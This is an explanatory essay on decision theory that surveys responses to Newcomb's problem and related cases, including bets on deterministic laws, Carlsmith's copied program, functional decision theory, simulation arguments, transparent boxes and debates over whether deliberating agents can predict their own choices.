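Sandgren and Williamson propose a change to CDT that gives this advice. You first cross out each outcome that you know could happen only if the laws were broken. You then rescale the probabilities of the remaining outcomes for each act and apply CDT as usual. Suzie crosses out the $10 win for Bet 1, which leaves a $1 loss, and the $10 loss for Bet 2, which leaves a $1 win, so she takes Bet 2.

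Sandgren and Williamson call this Selective Causal Decision Theory. They accept that if P is true and Suzie took Bet 1, she would win $10, but they say that acting on this counterfactual would be wishful thinking. Ahmed had anticipated the objection that only two of the four outcomes are open to her. He replied that a causal theory has to give weight to all four, because it evaluates an act by what would happen if the agent did it, even when she may be certain that she won't. Sandgren and Williamson answer that a causal theorist can decide which outcomes deserve consideration before she evaluates any such counterfactuals.

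The new rule changes nothing in ordinary life. A determinist choosing between soup and salad knows that one of the choices would break the laws of nature, but she doesn't know which, so she rules out neither. The rule also doesn't change the case for two-boxing when the predictor is merely very good, because a two-boxer can find a full box without breaking any law. But if a player knew that the laws guaranteed a correct prediction, she would have to rule out getting $1,001,000 and take one box.

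The difficulty is deciding how sure Suzie must be that an outcome would break a law before she may cross it out. Suppose she is only 99% confident that the past and the laws settle her bet in the way Billy describes. If she needs certainty, she crosses out nothing and goes back to Bet 1, which will nearly always lose. Sandgren and Williamson consider a lower threshold, which might be vague, and a rule that lets her ignore whatever she knows to be impossible, but they don't choose between the two.

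Ahmed makes the same point with probabilistic laws. Suppose the laws make it 80% likely that a past state Q obtained if you take the second of two bets, and 20% likely if you take the first. The first bet wins $3 if Q obtained and loses $1 if it didn't. The second wins $1 if Q obtained and loses $3 if it didn't. CDT recommends the first bet, even though it loses 20 cents on average and the second gains 20 cents.

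This version is much less awkward for a causal theorist because it is Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right four times in five, and she has already explained why she ignores averages of that kind. Some people win $3 on Bet 1, and all of them would have won less on Bet 2. Suzie's case is harder because the causal theorist can't point to anyone who has ever won on Bet 1.

### A different past, or an impossible world

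Another group of replies keeps CDT's rule but changes the counterfactuals. Cian Dorr argued in 2016 that we should hold the laws fixed and let the past differ. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* repeats one of Dorr's examples, in which Frank has spent his career defending a true deterministic law against a critic called Nancy. Lewis's account wrongly implies that if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, there would have been a miracle, the law would have been false, and Frank's career would have been devoted to a mistake.

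On Dorr's account, if someone had acted differently, the laws would still have held and the past would have been slightly different, perhaps only in the arrangement of some atoms. If Suzie took Bet 1, the world in 10 million BC would have been in a state that led to her taking it, and P would have been false. So CDT recommends that she take Bet 2 and that you endorse D. Dorr's account should still support two-boxing in the ordinary game, since moving a few atoms wouldn't normally put a million dollars in a box or take it out. A causal theorist who adopts the account has to keep her hand up in Newcomb on the past, but Elga suggests she could accept this, because hardly anyone cares about things like H.

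Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, object that someone might have good reasons to care about the exact past. A physicist, for example, might be about to publish a paper on whether the universe was ever in a certain precise state. Her evidence makes her almost certain that it was, and she believes in determinism. On Dorr's account, if she is going to say that it was, she would also have been right if she had denied it, because the past would then have been different. This gives her the same bad excuse for betting against her evidence as the person who denied D.

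Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* offers another counterexample, a bet like Suzie's with a small change to P. Suzie's P concerned the past, whatever it was, and the laws that actually hold, while Kment's concerns yesterday's actual state and the laws, whatever they are. If we hold the laws fixed and let the past vary, the new P stays the same whichever bet the agent takes, and CDT again recommends the bet that is sure to lose.

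Williamson and Sandgren would rather hold both the past and the laws fixed, which means considering impossible worlds, or descriptions of how things might be that contain a contradiction. In one such world, the past and the laws are the same as in ours, they determine that you will endorse D, and you deny it. Daniel Nolan, whose work they draw on, argues that a description can contain a contradiction without making every statement true. A world just like ours except that Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle is impossible, but it is much more like ours than a world in which every statement is true. If you deny D in a world where it is still true, you are wrong, so under CDT you should endorse it.

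Wolfgang Schwarz made a similar suggestion in 2014, but Williamson and Sandgren report that he was uneasy about it because it isn't clear how much a contradictory outcome is worth to anyone.

Williamson and Sandgren suggest that readers who don't like impossible worlds treat the bet as one about the laws of the actual world. If you had denied D, there would have been a miracle, but it would still be true that D holds in the actual world, so you would have lost. Someone could insist that the bet is about the laws of whatever world you would be in. Williamson and Sandgren reply that this isn't a coherent decision, because how your winnings depend on your act would itself depend on your act.

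Either method gives the right answer about the laws but doesn't help Suzie. If both the past and the laws are held fixed, so is P, and Bet 1 is better in both columns. Williamson and Sandgren illustrate the problem with a bet that pays $100 if you don't take it and costs $10 if you do. If you think you probably won't take it, you should take it according to CDT with everything held fixed. They therefore add the selective rule, which removes the $100 from the calculation. Under the combined theory, you still take both boxes in the ordinary game, endorse D and take Bet 2. The calculation first includes impossible outcomes, then removes those the agent knows to be impossible.

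### Letting the question decide

McNamara thinks the mistake is to look for one thing that we always hold fixed. If Caesar had fought in Korea, would he have used nuclear weapons or catapults? Either answer can be right, depending on whether we are talking about modern armies or about Caesar. In McNamara's view, the context raises a question, and we hold its answer fixed unless the act would causally affect that answer.

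When you make a decision, the relevant question is usually the one that divides the columns of your decision table, and you hold its answer fixed. In the bet on the laws, the question is whether D is true, so you endorse D. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box, so you take both boxes. This account avoids Elga's proof, which assumed that an agent makes suppositions in the same way in both of his cases.

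If Suzie asks what the past was like, she uses the original table and chooses Bet 1. If she asks whether the laws will hold, she uses Ahmed's redrawn table and chooses Bet 2. McNamara is certain that Bet 2 is the rational choice, and his full theory adds a method for handling such competing questions. Elga anticipated this approach and warned that it would be hard to say in general what an agent should hold fixed, especially when a decision mixes the two kinds of bet. Anyone who defends a theory whose advice depends on the question also needs to give Suzie a reason to prefer one question that doesn't rely on already knowing which bet wins.

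In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Melissa Fusco also denies that the agent must bring the same probabilities to both of Elga's cases. As the agent becomes inclined towards an act, she gains evidence about what the past and the laws have determined, and her credences shift. Fusco argues that a causal theorist who takes these shifts into account can escape the contradiction. The theory's advice may then depend on what the agent already expects to do, as it did for Lewis's pauper, who should buy armour only if he was fairly confident that he would.

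### Evidence if determined, causes if not

Kment gives up more of CDT than the others. He agrees with causal theorists that you should hold fixed whatever your decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. But he thinks you should evaluate each act assuming it is compatible with all those facts. Bet 1 is compatible with them only if P is false, so Suzie should value it at minus $1.

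He shows that this amounts to mixing the two decision theories. For each act, let *w* be the probability that facts beyond your influence determine what you do, given that they leave this act possible. Then:

value of the act = *w* × (its value according to EDT, if those facts determine what you do) + (1 − *w*) × (its value according to CDT, if they don't)

Someone who is certain of determinism should therefore follow EDT and take one box, even if the predictor is sometimes wrong. Someone who is certain that nothing determines her choice should follow CDT and take both boxes. For anyone who is certain of neither, Kment says the right choice depends on the details of what they believe.

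One-boxing wins even when *w* is very small. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and you think that if something has determined your choice, it is equally likely to have been either one. The evidential part then favours one box by $979,000, and the causal part favours two by $1,000. One-boxing therefore wins once *w* exceeds about one in a thousand, which corresponds to a credence of about two in a thousand that something has determined your choice. Very few people could be sure enough that their choice is undetermined to justify taking both boxes.

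A two-boxer will want to resist this, but she can't just repeat that two-boxing is better whatever is in the box. Bet 1 is also better whether P is true or false, so if she would take Bet 2 from Billy, she already accepts that such arguments sometimes fail. She can still object that Kment thinks they fail in too many cases. When the predictor makes a mistake, a two-boxer gets $1,001,000, and that can happen without any law of nature being broken.

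## The copied program: one decision that appears in two places

Billy's bet needed only Suzie and the distant past. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's case adds a second agent who does whatever the first one does. Imagine that you are a deterministic computer program and want money only for yourself. Somebody makes a perfect copy of you, moves it far away, and gives you both exactly the same inputs, including a simulated room with a whiteboard and some pens. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000. These are your payoffs:

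| | The copy sends | The copy keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You send | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You keep | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The sums are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice replacing the prediction. The case is also a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if neither is. Lewis argued in 1979 that such a game is a Newcomb problem for each player, because each player's choice can serve as a forecast of the other's.

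Your choice can't affect the copy's. Carlsmith puts the two of you so far apart that not even light could carry the news in time. Suppose you think it 1% likely that the copy will send. CDT then gives these expected sums:

- sending: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000
- keeping: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

So CDT recommends keeping, and would at any other credence. Carlsmith objects that you shouldn't expect $10,000 if you send. Unless a computer malfunctions, identical programs with identical inputs do the same thing, so if you send, the copy sends too and you get $1,000,000. If you keep, you get $1,000. He thinks it makes no sense to choose by comparing sums you know you won't get on average.

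### Controlling what you can't change

Carlsmith says you control what the copy does. If you want some words to appear on its whiteboard, you only have to write them on yours. If someone offered you ten million dollars to make the two whiteboards differ, you would fail, however whimsical you tried to be.

He distinguishes this kind of control from change. You change what is in your fridge if it holds milk on Monday and juice on Friday. You can't change the past like that. But suppose somebody copied you on Monday and you choose on Friday. If you send, it was true all along that your Monday state, given Friday's inputs, would lead to sending. Afterwards you could run an untouched backup from Monday on the same inputs and watch it send.

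This reverses van Inwagen's consequence argument, which starts from a past and laws that are not up to us. Carlsmith, a compatibilist, starts from the claim that you are free to send or keep. Only one of these acts fits your Monday state and the way the program runs, so he concludes that, in the sense that matters for deciding, you also choose what the past was leading to. Lewis would accept that you are free but reject the conclusion, since on his view a tiny miracle would let you act differently without any change to Monday.

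"Control" is a strong word for this. You can control a kettle without it controlling you, but the copy has exactly as much control over you as you have over it. Carlsmith accepts this and says that neither of you is the other's puppet. You control the copy only in the sense that its act matches yours, however you arrive at yours.

You can't break the correlation between your choice and your copy's by trying, as you could with most correlations. If people started choosing doughnuts in order to have grown up in Berlin, choosing a doughnut would soon stop being evidence of having grown up there. Carlsmith makes the same point about Newcomb's problem by imagining practice rounds with toy money. You reach for one box and then lunge for the second, or decide by counting the letters in a sentence, and the predictor is right every time. After enough rounds, you would feel that you could decide what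 the box held.

He admits that the feeling depends on very fine-grained prediction. If your copy's psychology differed slightly from yours, the two of you would soon act differently in the practice rounds. You might still choose alike when the money was real, and he thinks that in that case you should send the money, but the case is less vivid.

### What the causal theorist says about the copy

A causal theorist can agree that the copy will do what you do, but she denies that your sending helps cause the copy to send. Two clocks of the same make, set to the same time, strike noon together, but neither causes the other to strike, since the second would still strike if you stopped the first.

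Carlsmith could answer that the hand comes from outside the program. Even a surprising decision is part of how the program runs, so the copy makes it too. To get one program to send while the other keeps, somebody would have to interfere with only one of them.

The causal theorist can reply that the $10,000 is an average over the copy's possible acts, weighted by how likely she thought each one before treating her own act as evidence. It isn't a forecast of what she will get if she sends. This reply is consistent, but it leaves her giving weight to two outcomes that she knows won't occur, the same problem she had with Suzie's $10 win. If she accepts Sandgren and Williamson's rule, she can exclude those outcomes. That leaves $1,000,000 for sending and $1,000 for keeping, so she can send without becoming an evidential theorist.

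The case for keeping is much better when the two agents are merely alike. Neal describes two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who have each arranged for their employer to pay the other $1,000,000. At the last minute, each learns that she can cancel the payment she arranged and take $1,000 for herself. They care only about money and will never meet again. If Alice leaves the payment alone, that is some evidence that people like her do so, and therefore that Sue will. EDT recommends leaving it if doing so would raise Alice's probability that Sue does the same by more than 0.0005, and cancelling would lower it by more than 0.0005. Neal calculates that Alice's choice will have this effect unless she already knows as much about such people as she would learn from watching a thousand of them, half of whom left the payment alone.

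Neal thinks Alice and Sue should both take the $1,000. If embezzlers from one population were paired at random, those who left the payment alone would average $1,000 less, since everyone would face the same mix of partners. If there were several groups and people met only partners from their own, those who left the payment alone might do better, because more of them would come from generous groups. But Alice's decision about the payment doesn't change which group she belongs to.

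This comparison doesn't work for Carlsmith's copies. A program that sends would never be paired with one that keeps, however many pairs you made, so no keeper would profit from a sender.

### Leslie's double

*Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, published thirty years before Carlsmith's essay, tried to describe what an agent does to a double without calling it causation. In Leslie's example, a man crossing a plain comes to what looks like an enormous mirror. He pushes his hand against it and feels flesh. The universe is symmetric and deterministic, and he has met his double, who does everything he does with left and right reversed. If the man throws a stone and kills a bird, his double kills another.

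The man still throws only one stone. If he sees a snake creeping up on his double, he is frightened by the other snake, which must be creeping up on him. Each of them runs because of his own fear. But Leslie argues that by throwing a stone, the man ensures that his double throws one, because if he were to throw, his double would. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing". It works in both directions, so the double also ensures the man's throw.

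Leslie applies this to Newcomb's problem by giving the predictor a computer model of the player that runs faster than the player. If you take the $1,000, you ensure that your model has already taken its model of the $1,000. The predictor saw it do so and left the opaque box empty. You ensure something about the past, but every cause still comes before its effect. Leslie would also let a much cruder model guide his choice, even one that was right only 60% of the time.

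However, Leslie thinks that while you can ensure behaviour that has the same kind of basis as your own, you can't ensure the basis itself. Suppose a gene inclines people to smoke and also gives them a terrible disease. By smoking, you might tend to ensure that your identical twin smokes, but not that your twin has the gene or gets the disease. Leslie can therefore take one box without also advising the son in Nozick's example to play baseball for his health.

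The limit is hard to justify. Suppose the man doesn't throw his stone, and we ask what would have happened if he had. If we hold the laws fixed and let the earlier state vary, his double would have thrown too, but only because the double's earlier state would also have been different. On this reading of "if", the man ensures what led to the double's throw as well as the throw itself. Carlsmith is willing to accept that kind of consequence. If Leslie isn't, he needs another reason to say that the man ensures the throw but not its causes.

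### Choosing the program

In an online discussion in March 2023, someone asked how taking one box could help once the predictor had already filled it. Another participant replied with a formula. Let *p* be a function that describes everything the player's brain does, so that *p*(*t*) is what she is thinking at time *t*. Her thoughts at *t*₂, when she chooses, settle what she takes, and *D* reads the choice off those thoughts. The predictor, Ω, fills the opaque box according to *p*:

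- Ω(*p*) = $1,000,000 if *D*(*p*(*t*₂)) = one box
- Ω(*p*) = $0 if *D*(*p*(*t*₂)) = both boxes

Any *p* finds the million if it takes one box and an empty box if it takes both. A late change of mind doesn't help, because it is part of *p* too. The participant concluded that you can choose your program but not your decision. He thought CDT's advice would suit an onlooker who could switch the player's decision from outside, but not the player.

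The formula is right for a perfect predictor who can read the player's whole brain, but not for Neal's predictor, who looks up what other people in the player's category did. That predictor may leave the box empty even for a *p* that takes one box.

Even with a perfect predictor, it isn't clear what the player would have to do to "choose the program." Her brain was already running *p* when the predictor examined it. The participant himself insisted that a brain can't step outside the causal order and install a different algorithm. If he is right, the player standing in front of the boxes can't select *p* any more than she can select the prediction.

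An engineer who is building a player before the examination can use the advice, and so can a player who still has a week to train herself. The same advice follows from CDT, since their work will affect the prediction. Once the examination is over, though, the formula only ranks programs. It supports the evaluative "should", as when we say that the night watchman should have been a light sleeper.

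To turn this into advice for a player who is still deciding, we have to add that taking one box settles which *p* she has been running all along. That is Carlsmith's control over the past again, and the formula gives no separate argument for it. The person who had asked the question also rightly pointed out that if a prediction meant you couldn't choose, you couldn't choose between salad and pizza once somebody had predicted your lunch, yet you still have a reason to think about which to eat.

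### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017, and Levinstein and Soares defended it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). FDT is meant to give advice that an agent can still use. Under FDT, you should treat your decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results.

A function gives the same output for the same input wherever anyone computes it. If two calculators multiply 7 by 8, they both show 56, although neither affects the other. In Carlsmith's case, you and the copy are computing the same function. So when you suppose that it outputs "send", you have to suppose that you and the copy both send, and you get $1,000,000. If the predictor forecasts your choice by computing your decision function, the same reasoning supports taking one box.

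FDT differs from EDT when the correlation has a source other than a shared decision function. In Nozick's example, the gene doesn't compute the son's decision function, so supposing that the function outputs "baseball" doesn't change his genes. Under FDT, he should therefore become an academic if he prefers that. This is close to the distinction Leslie wanted to draw, but with a better justification.

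It also answers the complaint that the player can't select her program. She only has to work out what to do, and working it out is how the function gets its output in her case. She can still do this after the examination, so the advice uses the deliberative "should".

But FDT asks her to consider what would happen under each output of the function, and one of those outputs is mathematically impossible. If the function in fact outputs "keep", then supposing that it outputs "send" is like supposing that 7 times 8 is 54. To reason from that supposition, we would need to know which other truths of arithmetic to hold fixed, and FDT's defenders have no complete account of this. Williamson and Sandgren had to appeal to impossible worlds for a similar reason, though their worlds contained a broken law rather than false arithmetic.

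The theory's advice also depends on how the predictor works. A predictor who sorts people by education isn't computing anyone's decision function. One who scans a brain might be running the player's reasoning or might only be detecting a sign that accompanies it. Nozick's rules don't specify which, so the player has to estimate it. A two-boxer can also accept that she and the predictor compute the same function but deny that this makes her responsible for the predictor's output.

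### Ranking decision rules by what they earn

To rank programs, we need to define doing well. The statistician Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, takes the point of view of a policy-maker who could impose one decision rule on a whole population, perhaps by teaching it in schools. For this policy-maker, the best rule is the one that would give people the highest average payoff.

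Sjölander proves that CDT never does worse than EDT by this test if people's beliefs about the relevant averages are correct and the rule affects their payoffs only through what they do. Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition, because the predictor may notice signs of the rule itself in the player's eye movements or neural activity and fill the box accordingly.

Let *x* be the visible sum and *z* the large one. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT would raise the probability that the predictor forecasts two boxes. Assume the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. Under CDT, everyone collects the extra *x*, but on average each person loses *z* × Δ from the opaque box. So CDT earns more if Δ < *x*/*z*, which is 0.001 with the usual sums:

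| Δ | Which rule earns more on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | CDT, by $1,000 |
| 0.001 | Neither |
| 0.01 | EDT, by $9,000 |
| 1 | EDT, by $999,000 |

We can't infer Δ from the predictor's past accuracy. Suppose it predicts from age and sex, and has been accurate because older people mostly take one box and younger people mostly take both. If schools now taught everyone to take one box, the forecasts would stay the same, because nobody's age or sex would have changed. Δ would be zero, and the lessons would cost each person who switched $1,000.

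Sjölander's calculation covers any rule that gives everybody the same advice, as long as the predictor responds only to what that advice is. It doesn't treat FDT separately, but it implies that if FDT recommends one box, people who follow it earn the same as people who follow EDT.

A two-boxer can accept all of this. The policy-maker is asking what her lessons would cause, and if Δ is large, a causal decision theorist in her position would teach people to take one box. Once the predictor has filled a player's box, the ranking shows only that a different education might have paid that player better. If the lesson came after the predictor filled the box, it couldn't affect the forecast, so Δ would be zero and CDT would come out ahead.

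### When you might be the copy

If the predictor works by simulation, a player can have causal grounds for taking one box without backward causation. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that anything able to predict all your behaviour counts as another copy of you. He imagines a player whose mind wanders to a summer camp counsellor who once scolded him for hiding candy bars. The player counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Aaronson argues that to be sure of predicting this choice, a predictor would have to follow the player's thoughts in such detail that it was running a copy of him.

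If so, you can't tell whether you are the player or the copy. Pinching yourself won't help, because the copy does the same. If you are the copy, you choose before the predictor decides whether to fill the box, and your choice affects that decision through ordinary causation.

Neal works this out with an even chance of being either. He compares what the real player gets if you take one box with what the real player gets if you take both:

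- If you are the real player, taking one box costs $1,000.
- If you are the simulation, taking one box brings the real player an extra $1,000,000.
- The average gain is ½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

So CDT recommends one box. The result doesn't depend on how accurate the simulation is, because each difference in payoff is the same whatever the other "you" does. It also holds without an even chance, as long as your credence that you are the simulation is above about one in a thousand.

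The calculation assumes that the simulated person cares how much the real one receives. Carlsmith asks what happens if each cares only about itself. The simulation expects the predictor to switch it off as soon as it has chosen, so it has no use for the money. If you are also 99% sure that both versions will take two boxes, one-boxing is worth ½ × $10,000, or $5,000, and two-boxing is worth ½ × $11,000, or $5,500. CDT then recommends two-boxing again.

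Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, since the simulated person thinks almost exactly as the real one does and doesn't know that she is simulated. He also doubts that it is coherent, because someone who cared only about "me" in such a narrow sense would have no reason to care about herself tomorrow. This argument seems too quick, since most people care about their own future in a way that they don't care about a twin's. A simulated person might reasonably see the real player's million as someone else's money. Carlsmith's programs are selfish by stipulation, so doubts about which one you are won't lead a causal theorist to send.

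A reader asked what the simulated player would find in the box. Aaronson, in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, replied that it didn't matter. Knowing that you might be the simulation should change what you do, but your aim is still to enrich the real you. He contrasted this with Elga's puzzle about Dr Evil, whose enemies have made a replica of him and will punish it unless it surrenders. Dr Evil can't tell whether he is the replica, so he has a reason to surrender, but only if the replica would mind being punished. Aaronson admitted that he could accept both solutions only if he found some difference between the cases. He suggested that Newcomb's problem doesn't specify what a simulated player wants, so we may as well go by what the real one wants.

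Neal also argues against treating the player and her simulations as a single person who makes a single choice. If the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, and all the players can randomise, the best plan is to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983. A single simulation that takes both boxes doesn't change the prediction, and the real player occasionally picks up the extra $1,000. She gains an average of eight cents over always taking one box, but the players can earn this only if they sometimes act differently while following the same plan.

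Some two-boxers will say that a game with a simulated player isn't Newcomb's problem, because the player is supposed to know that the box has already been filled or left empty. Neal accepts that this may be right. The predictor also has to make sure that neither version can tell which one it is. If the simulation saw a sign that it was a simulation, it could take one box for the real player's sake, and the real player, seeing no such sign, would know she was real and could take both, making the prediction wrong. Her choice could no longer affect whether the box was filled, so under CDT she should take the $1,000 as well.

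## The announced prediction: deciding when you know what you will do

A Newcomb player normally can't see what the predictor expected. Now suppose both boxes are transparent. The first still contains $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second only if it foresees that you will take that box alone after seeing what is in both. You see either a million dollars or an empty box next to the $1,000, and then choose.

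With the boxes open, EDT joins CDT in recommending that you take both. EDT recommended one box when the contents were hidden because taking only that box was good news about what it held. If you are looking at the million, leaving the $1,000 tells you nothing new about it. If *S* is the box's being full and *A* is any act you think you might do, then *P*(*S* | *A*) = *P*(*S*) = 1 once you have seen the million, so EDT recommends taking the extra $1,000 too. According to Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Bermúdez thinks that much the same is true of realistic cases with closed boxes, because the player can find out whatever is readily available about the prediction before she chooses. Her choice then adds no news, and the two theories agree.

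Both theories therefore advise a player who sees the million to take the $1,000 too. But a player who would follow this advice will almost never see the million, because an accurate predictor will have foreseen that she would follow it.

### Four policies

Your policy in this game consists of what you would do on seeing a full box and what you would do on seeing an empty one. There are four possible policies. If the predictor is infallible, your policy limits what you can find:

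| Your policy | Could you find the box full? | Could you find it empty? |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | Yes | No, because you would take it alone |
| Always take both | No, because you would take both | Yes |
| One if full, both if empty | Yes | Yes |
| Both if full, one if empty | No, because you would take both | No, because you would take it alone |

Let *s* be the state of the box you see, full or empty, and let *f*(*s*) be what you do on seeing it. Let *r* be the predictor's rule, which maps "one" to full and "both" to empty. The predictor needs an *s* for which *r*(*f*(*s*)) = *s*. This equation has one solution if you always do the same thing, two if you take one box when it is full and both when it is empty, and none if you do the reverse.

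A player who always takes one box would leave the $1,000 behind even if she saw that her box was empty. She never has to make this seemingly foolish choice, because the predictor empties the box only for players who will take both. If she would take both on seeing an empty box but only one on seeing a full box, either prediction would be correct, so the rules allow the predictor to leave her with either $1,000,000 or $1,000.

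As in the sealed game, a player who can still train herself before the examination should learn to take one box, but here she should learn to do so whatever she sees. That advice is harder to give to someone already looking at the million. In the sealed game, a one-boxer could say she didn't yet know which past she had, but here she can see it, and the million won't disappear if she picks up the other box. She can still point out that nobody has ever left an infallible predictor's game with $1,001,000.

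### The defiant player

A player who knows what is in the second box might take both boxes if it is full and only the second if it is empty. She would then always do the opposite of the prediction. This is bilking again, with the prediction as the earlier event. She would leave with $1,001,000 or nothing, the two results that are impossible if the predictor is infallible.

A predictor could still predict her choice infallibly. Suppose it leaves the box empty, writes "She will take only the empty box" on a piece of paper, and locks the paper in a drawer. The note will be correct, because the predictor knows exactly what she would do on seeing a full box or an empty one. But it cannot use the box to show her a correct prediction, whether it fills the box or leaves it empty.

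Parents of contrary small children are in this position. A father may know that if he tells his daughter she is going to wear the red boots, she will wear the blue ones. He can't give her an accurate prediction of which boots she will wear, but he can give one to her mother.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) claims that if an agent is free to choose, we cannot always predict what she will do, even if we know everything about her and her situation and she doesn't decide at random. The defiant player supports this claim only if she has to hear the prediction. The prediction is then part of the situation she responds to, and every prediction the predictor could give her would be false. If the predictor keeps it from her, she is easier to predict than most people, because she follows a simple rule.

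An infallible predictor can foresee what a defiant player will do but can't truthfully announce it to her. With such a predictor, the transparent game needs a rule that keeps defiant players out. A fallible predictor could let her play, be wrong about her every time, and still have an excellent record with everyone else.

### Can you deliberate about what you know you will do?

A player who sees the million and believes the predictor is infallible can infer that she will take one box. She may then wonder whether she has anything left to decide.

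According to a view older than Nozick's article, nobody can deliberate about what she already knows she will do. If you know you will order the soup, you can still read the rest of the menu, but not to decide what to order. Carl Ginet held a version of this view in 1962, as Wlodek Rabinowicz (2002) notes in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, and Richard Taylor defended a similar one soon afterwards.

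In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Isaac Levi says that every option must be a "serious possibility", meaning that the agent's full beliefs don't rule it out. If the player is certain that she will take one box, taking both is no longer an option for her, even though she could reach out and do it.

Levi and Wolfgang Spohn also defend the much stronger claim that while you are deciding between red and white wine, you shouldn't assign any probability to your choosing the red, not even 70%. Other people may assign one, and so may you before you start deliberating. Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd to have subjective probabilities for things under one's own control. Alan Hájek quotes this remark in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) and replies that he doesn't find it absurd.

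### Betting on your own dinner

The main argument for the stronger claim depends on a standard way of measuring belief. If you would pay up to 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains tomorrow, your probability of rain is 0.7. The method works for rain because your bet doesn't affect the weather.

Rabinowicz reconstructs Spohn's argument with numbers that also fit the wine. Suppose you would enjoy red more than white by an amount worth $4 to you, and someone offers you bets that you will order white:

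- One bet costs $10 and returns $15. You would gain $5, which more than makes up for the worse wine, so you should buy the bet and order white.
- Another costs $4 and returns $6. You would gain only $2, so you should refuse the bet and order red.

Each bet costs two thirds of what it returns, so you should treat both alike if your willingness to bet measured how likely you thought you were to order white. But you look only at the gain. Spohn concludes that you have no betting rate for your own choice, and therefore no probability for it.

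Levi's version starts from your preference for red:

1. Someone offers you a bet that returns $10 if you order red.
2. You can buy the bet and order red together, so it is worth buying at any price up to $10.
3. If your betting rate is your probability, you are therefore certain that you will order red.
4. White is then no longer a serious possibility, so it isn't an option.
5. The same reasoning removes everything except the best options from any choice, which leaves the principles of rational choice with nothing to rule out.

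To avoid this result, Levi denies that you should have such probabilities. He thinks they would contribute nothing to your deliberation, though he doesn't think having them would be incoherent.

Rabinowicz objects to the second step because you may be willing to buy the bet and order red as a package without being willing to buy the bet on its own. He compares this to a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to swerve and accelerate but not to accelerate if she has any doubt that she will swerve. Levi replies that a deliberating agent controls the whole package, so she has no room for that doubt. This seems right about a person who controls both choices, but it also means the bet no longer measures what she believed before anyone offered it.

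Hájek makes the same point about measurement with an example about sleep. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. But if he had a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, he would still be awake at five in the morning. The bet would lower his confidence, which was high before he had it. Bets on our own choices interfere with those choices in the same way, so he concludes that we should stop identifying probabilities with betting rates.

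This is a convincing reply. Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that would avoid the interference. You agree on a price for a bet that you will order white, and someone else decides whether you must buy the bet or sell it. If you have no idea which it will be, you have no new reason to order either wine, and if you are cautious, you will accept the arrangement only if the price matches your probability. Rabinowicz admits that people hardly ever have no idea at all, but the example shows that your probability could exist even if nobody could easily measure it.

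### What Levi's view would do to Newcomb's problem

Levi thinks Newcomb's problem, as people usually describe it, isn't a proper decision problem. He takes the predictor's skill to mean that people nearly always do what it has predicted. To apply EDT, you instead need to know how likely each prediction is given what you do. You can't work that out from the predictor's skill, in Levi's sense, without also knowing how common each prediction is.

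For example, suppose people do what the predictor expects 99% of the time, but it expects one box in only 100 of 100,000 games. In those 100 games, 99 players take one box and find the million. In the other 99,900, the predictor is wrong about 999 players, who take one box and find nothing. So of the 1,098 people who take one box, only 9% get the million. These figures imply that about 1.1% of all players take one box. A player who applies that rate to herself assigns a probability to her own choice, and Levi says she can't use such a probability while deliberating.

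An evidential theorist can avoid this by measuring the predictor's skill given what you do, as Neal does. Rabinowicz makes the general point that you can have probabilities for outcomes given your acts without having probabilities for the acts themselves.

He adds that if you know the probabilities in both directions, you can't help having a probability for your own act. Let *a* be the probability that you take one box and *b* the probability that the predictor expects you to. If you think the predictor is right 90% of the time in both directions, then:

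- *a* = 0.9*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*)
- *b* = 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*)

The only solution is *a* = *b* = 0.5. A player who accepts those two figures for her own game must think she is equally likely to take one box or both, even while she is deciding.

### What an agent can believe about herself

James Joyce replied to Levi in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002). He argues that CDT doesn't require agents to predict their own acts, and that Levi relies on a flawed way of measuring belief. He also holds that agents must be able to form beliefs about their own acts while deliberating, because any plausible account of human freedom depends on this ability, but that these beliefs play no part in justifying the acts.

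Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, argues that this agent's beliefs about her immediate acts are so closely tied to the causes of those acts that she can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation. If you have ordered red wine every Friday for ten years but decide on white tonight, your decision is better evidence of what you will order than your past orders are.

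Hájek thinks it odd that onlookers can have probabilities for your choice while you, who know more about your own inclinations, cannot. Even while deliberating, you can judge that you are more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port, and that either is more likely than drinking a shot of petrol. He also points out that the missing probabilities would not be limited to your own choices. If you believe that your twin will choose as you do, then having no probability for your choice means having none for your twin's.

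He also has a good answer to Levi's worry about options. A person may be certain that she will choose rationally and still need to work out which choice is rational. And in the ordinary sense of "available", the white is still available to you when you are certain that you will order the red.

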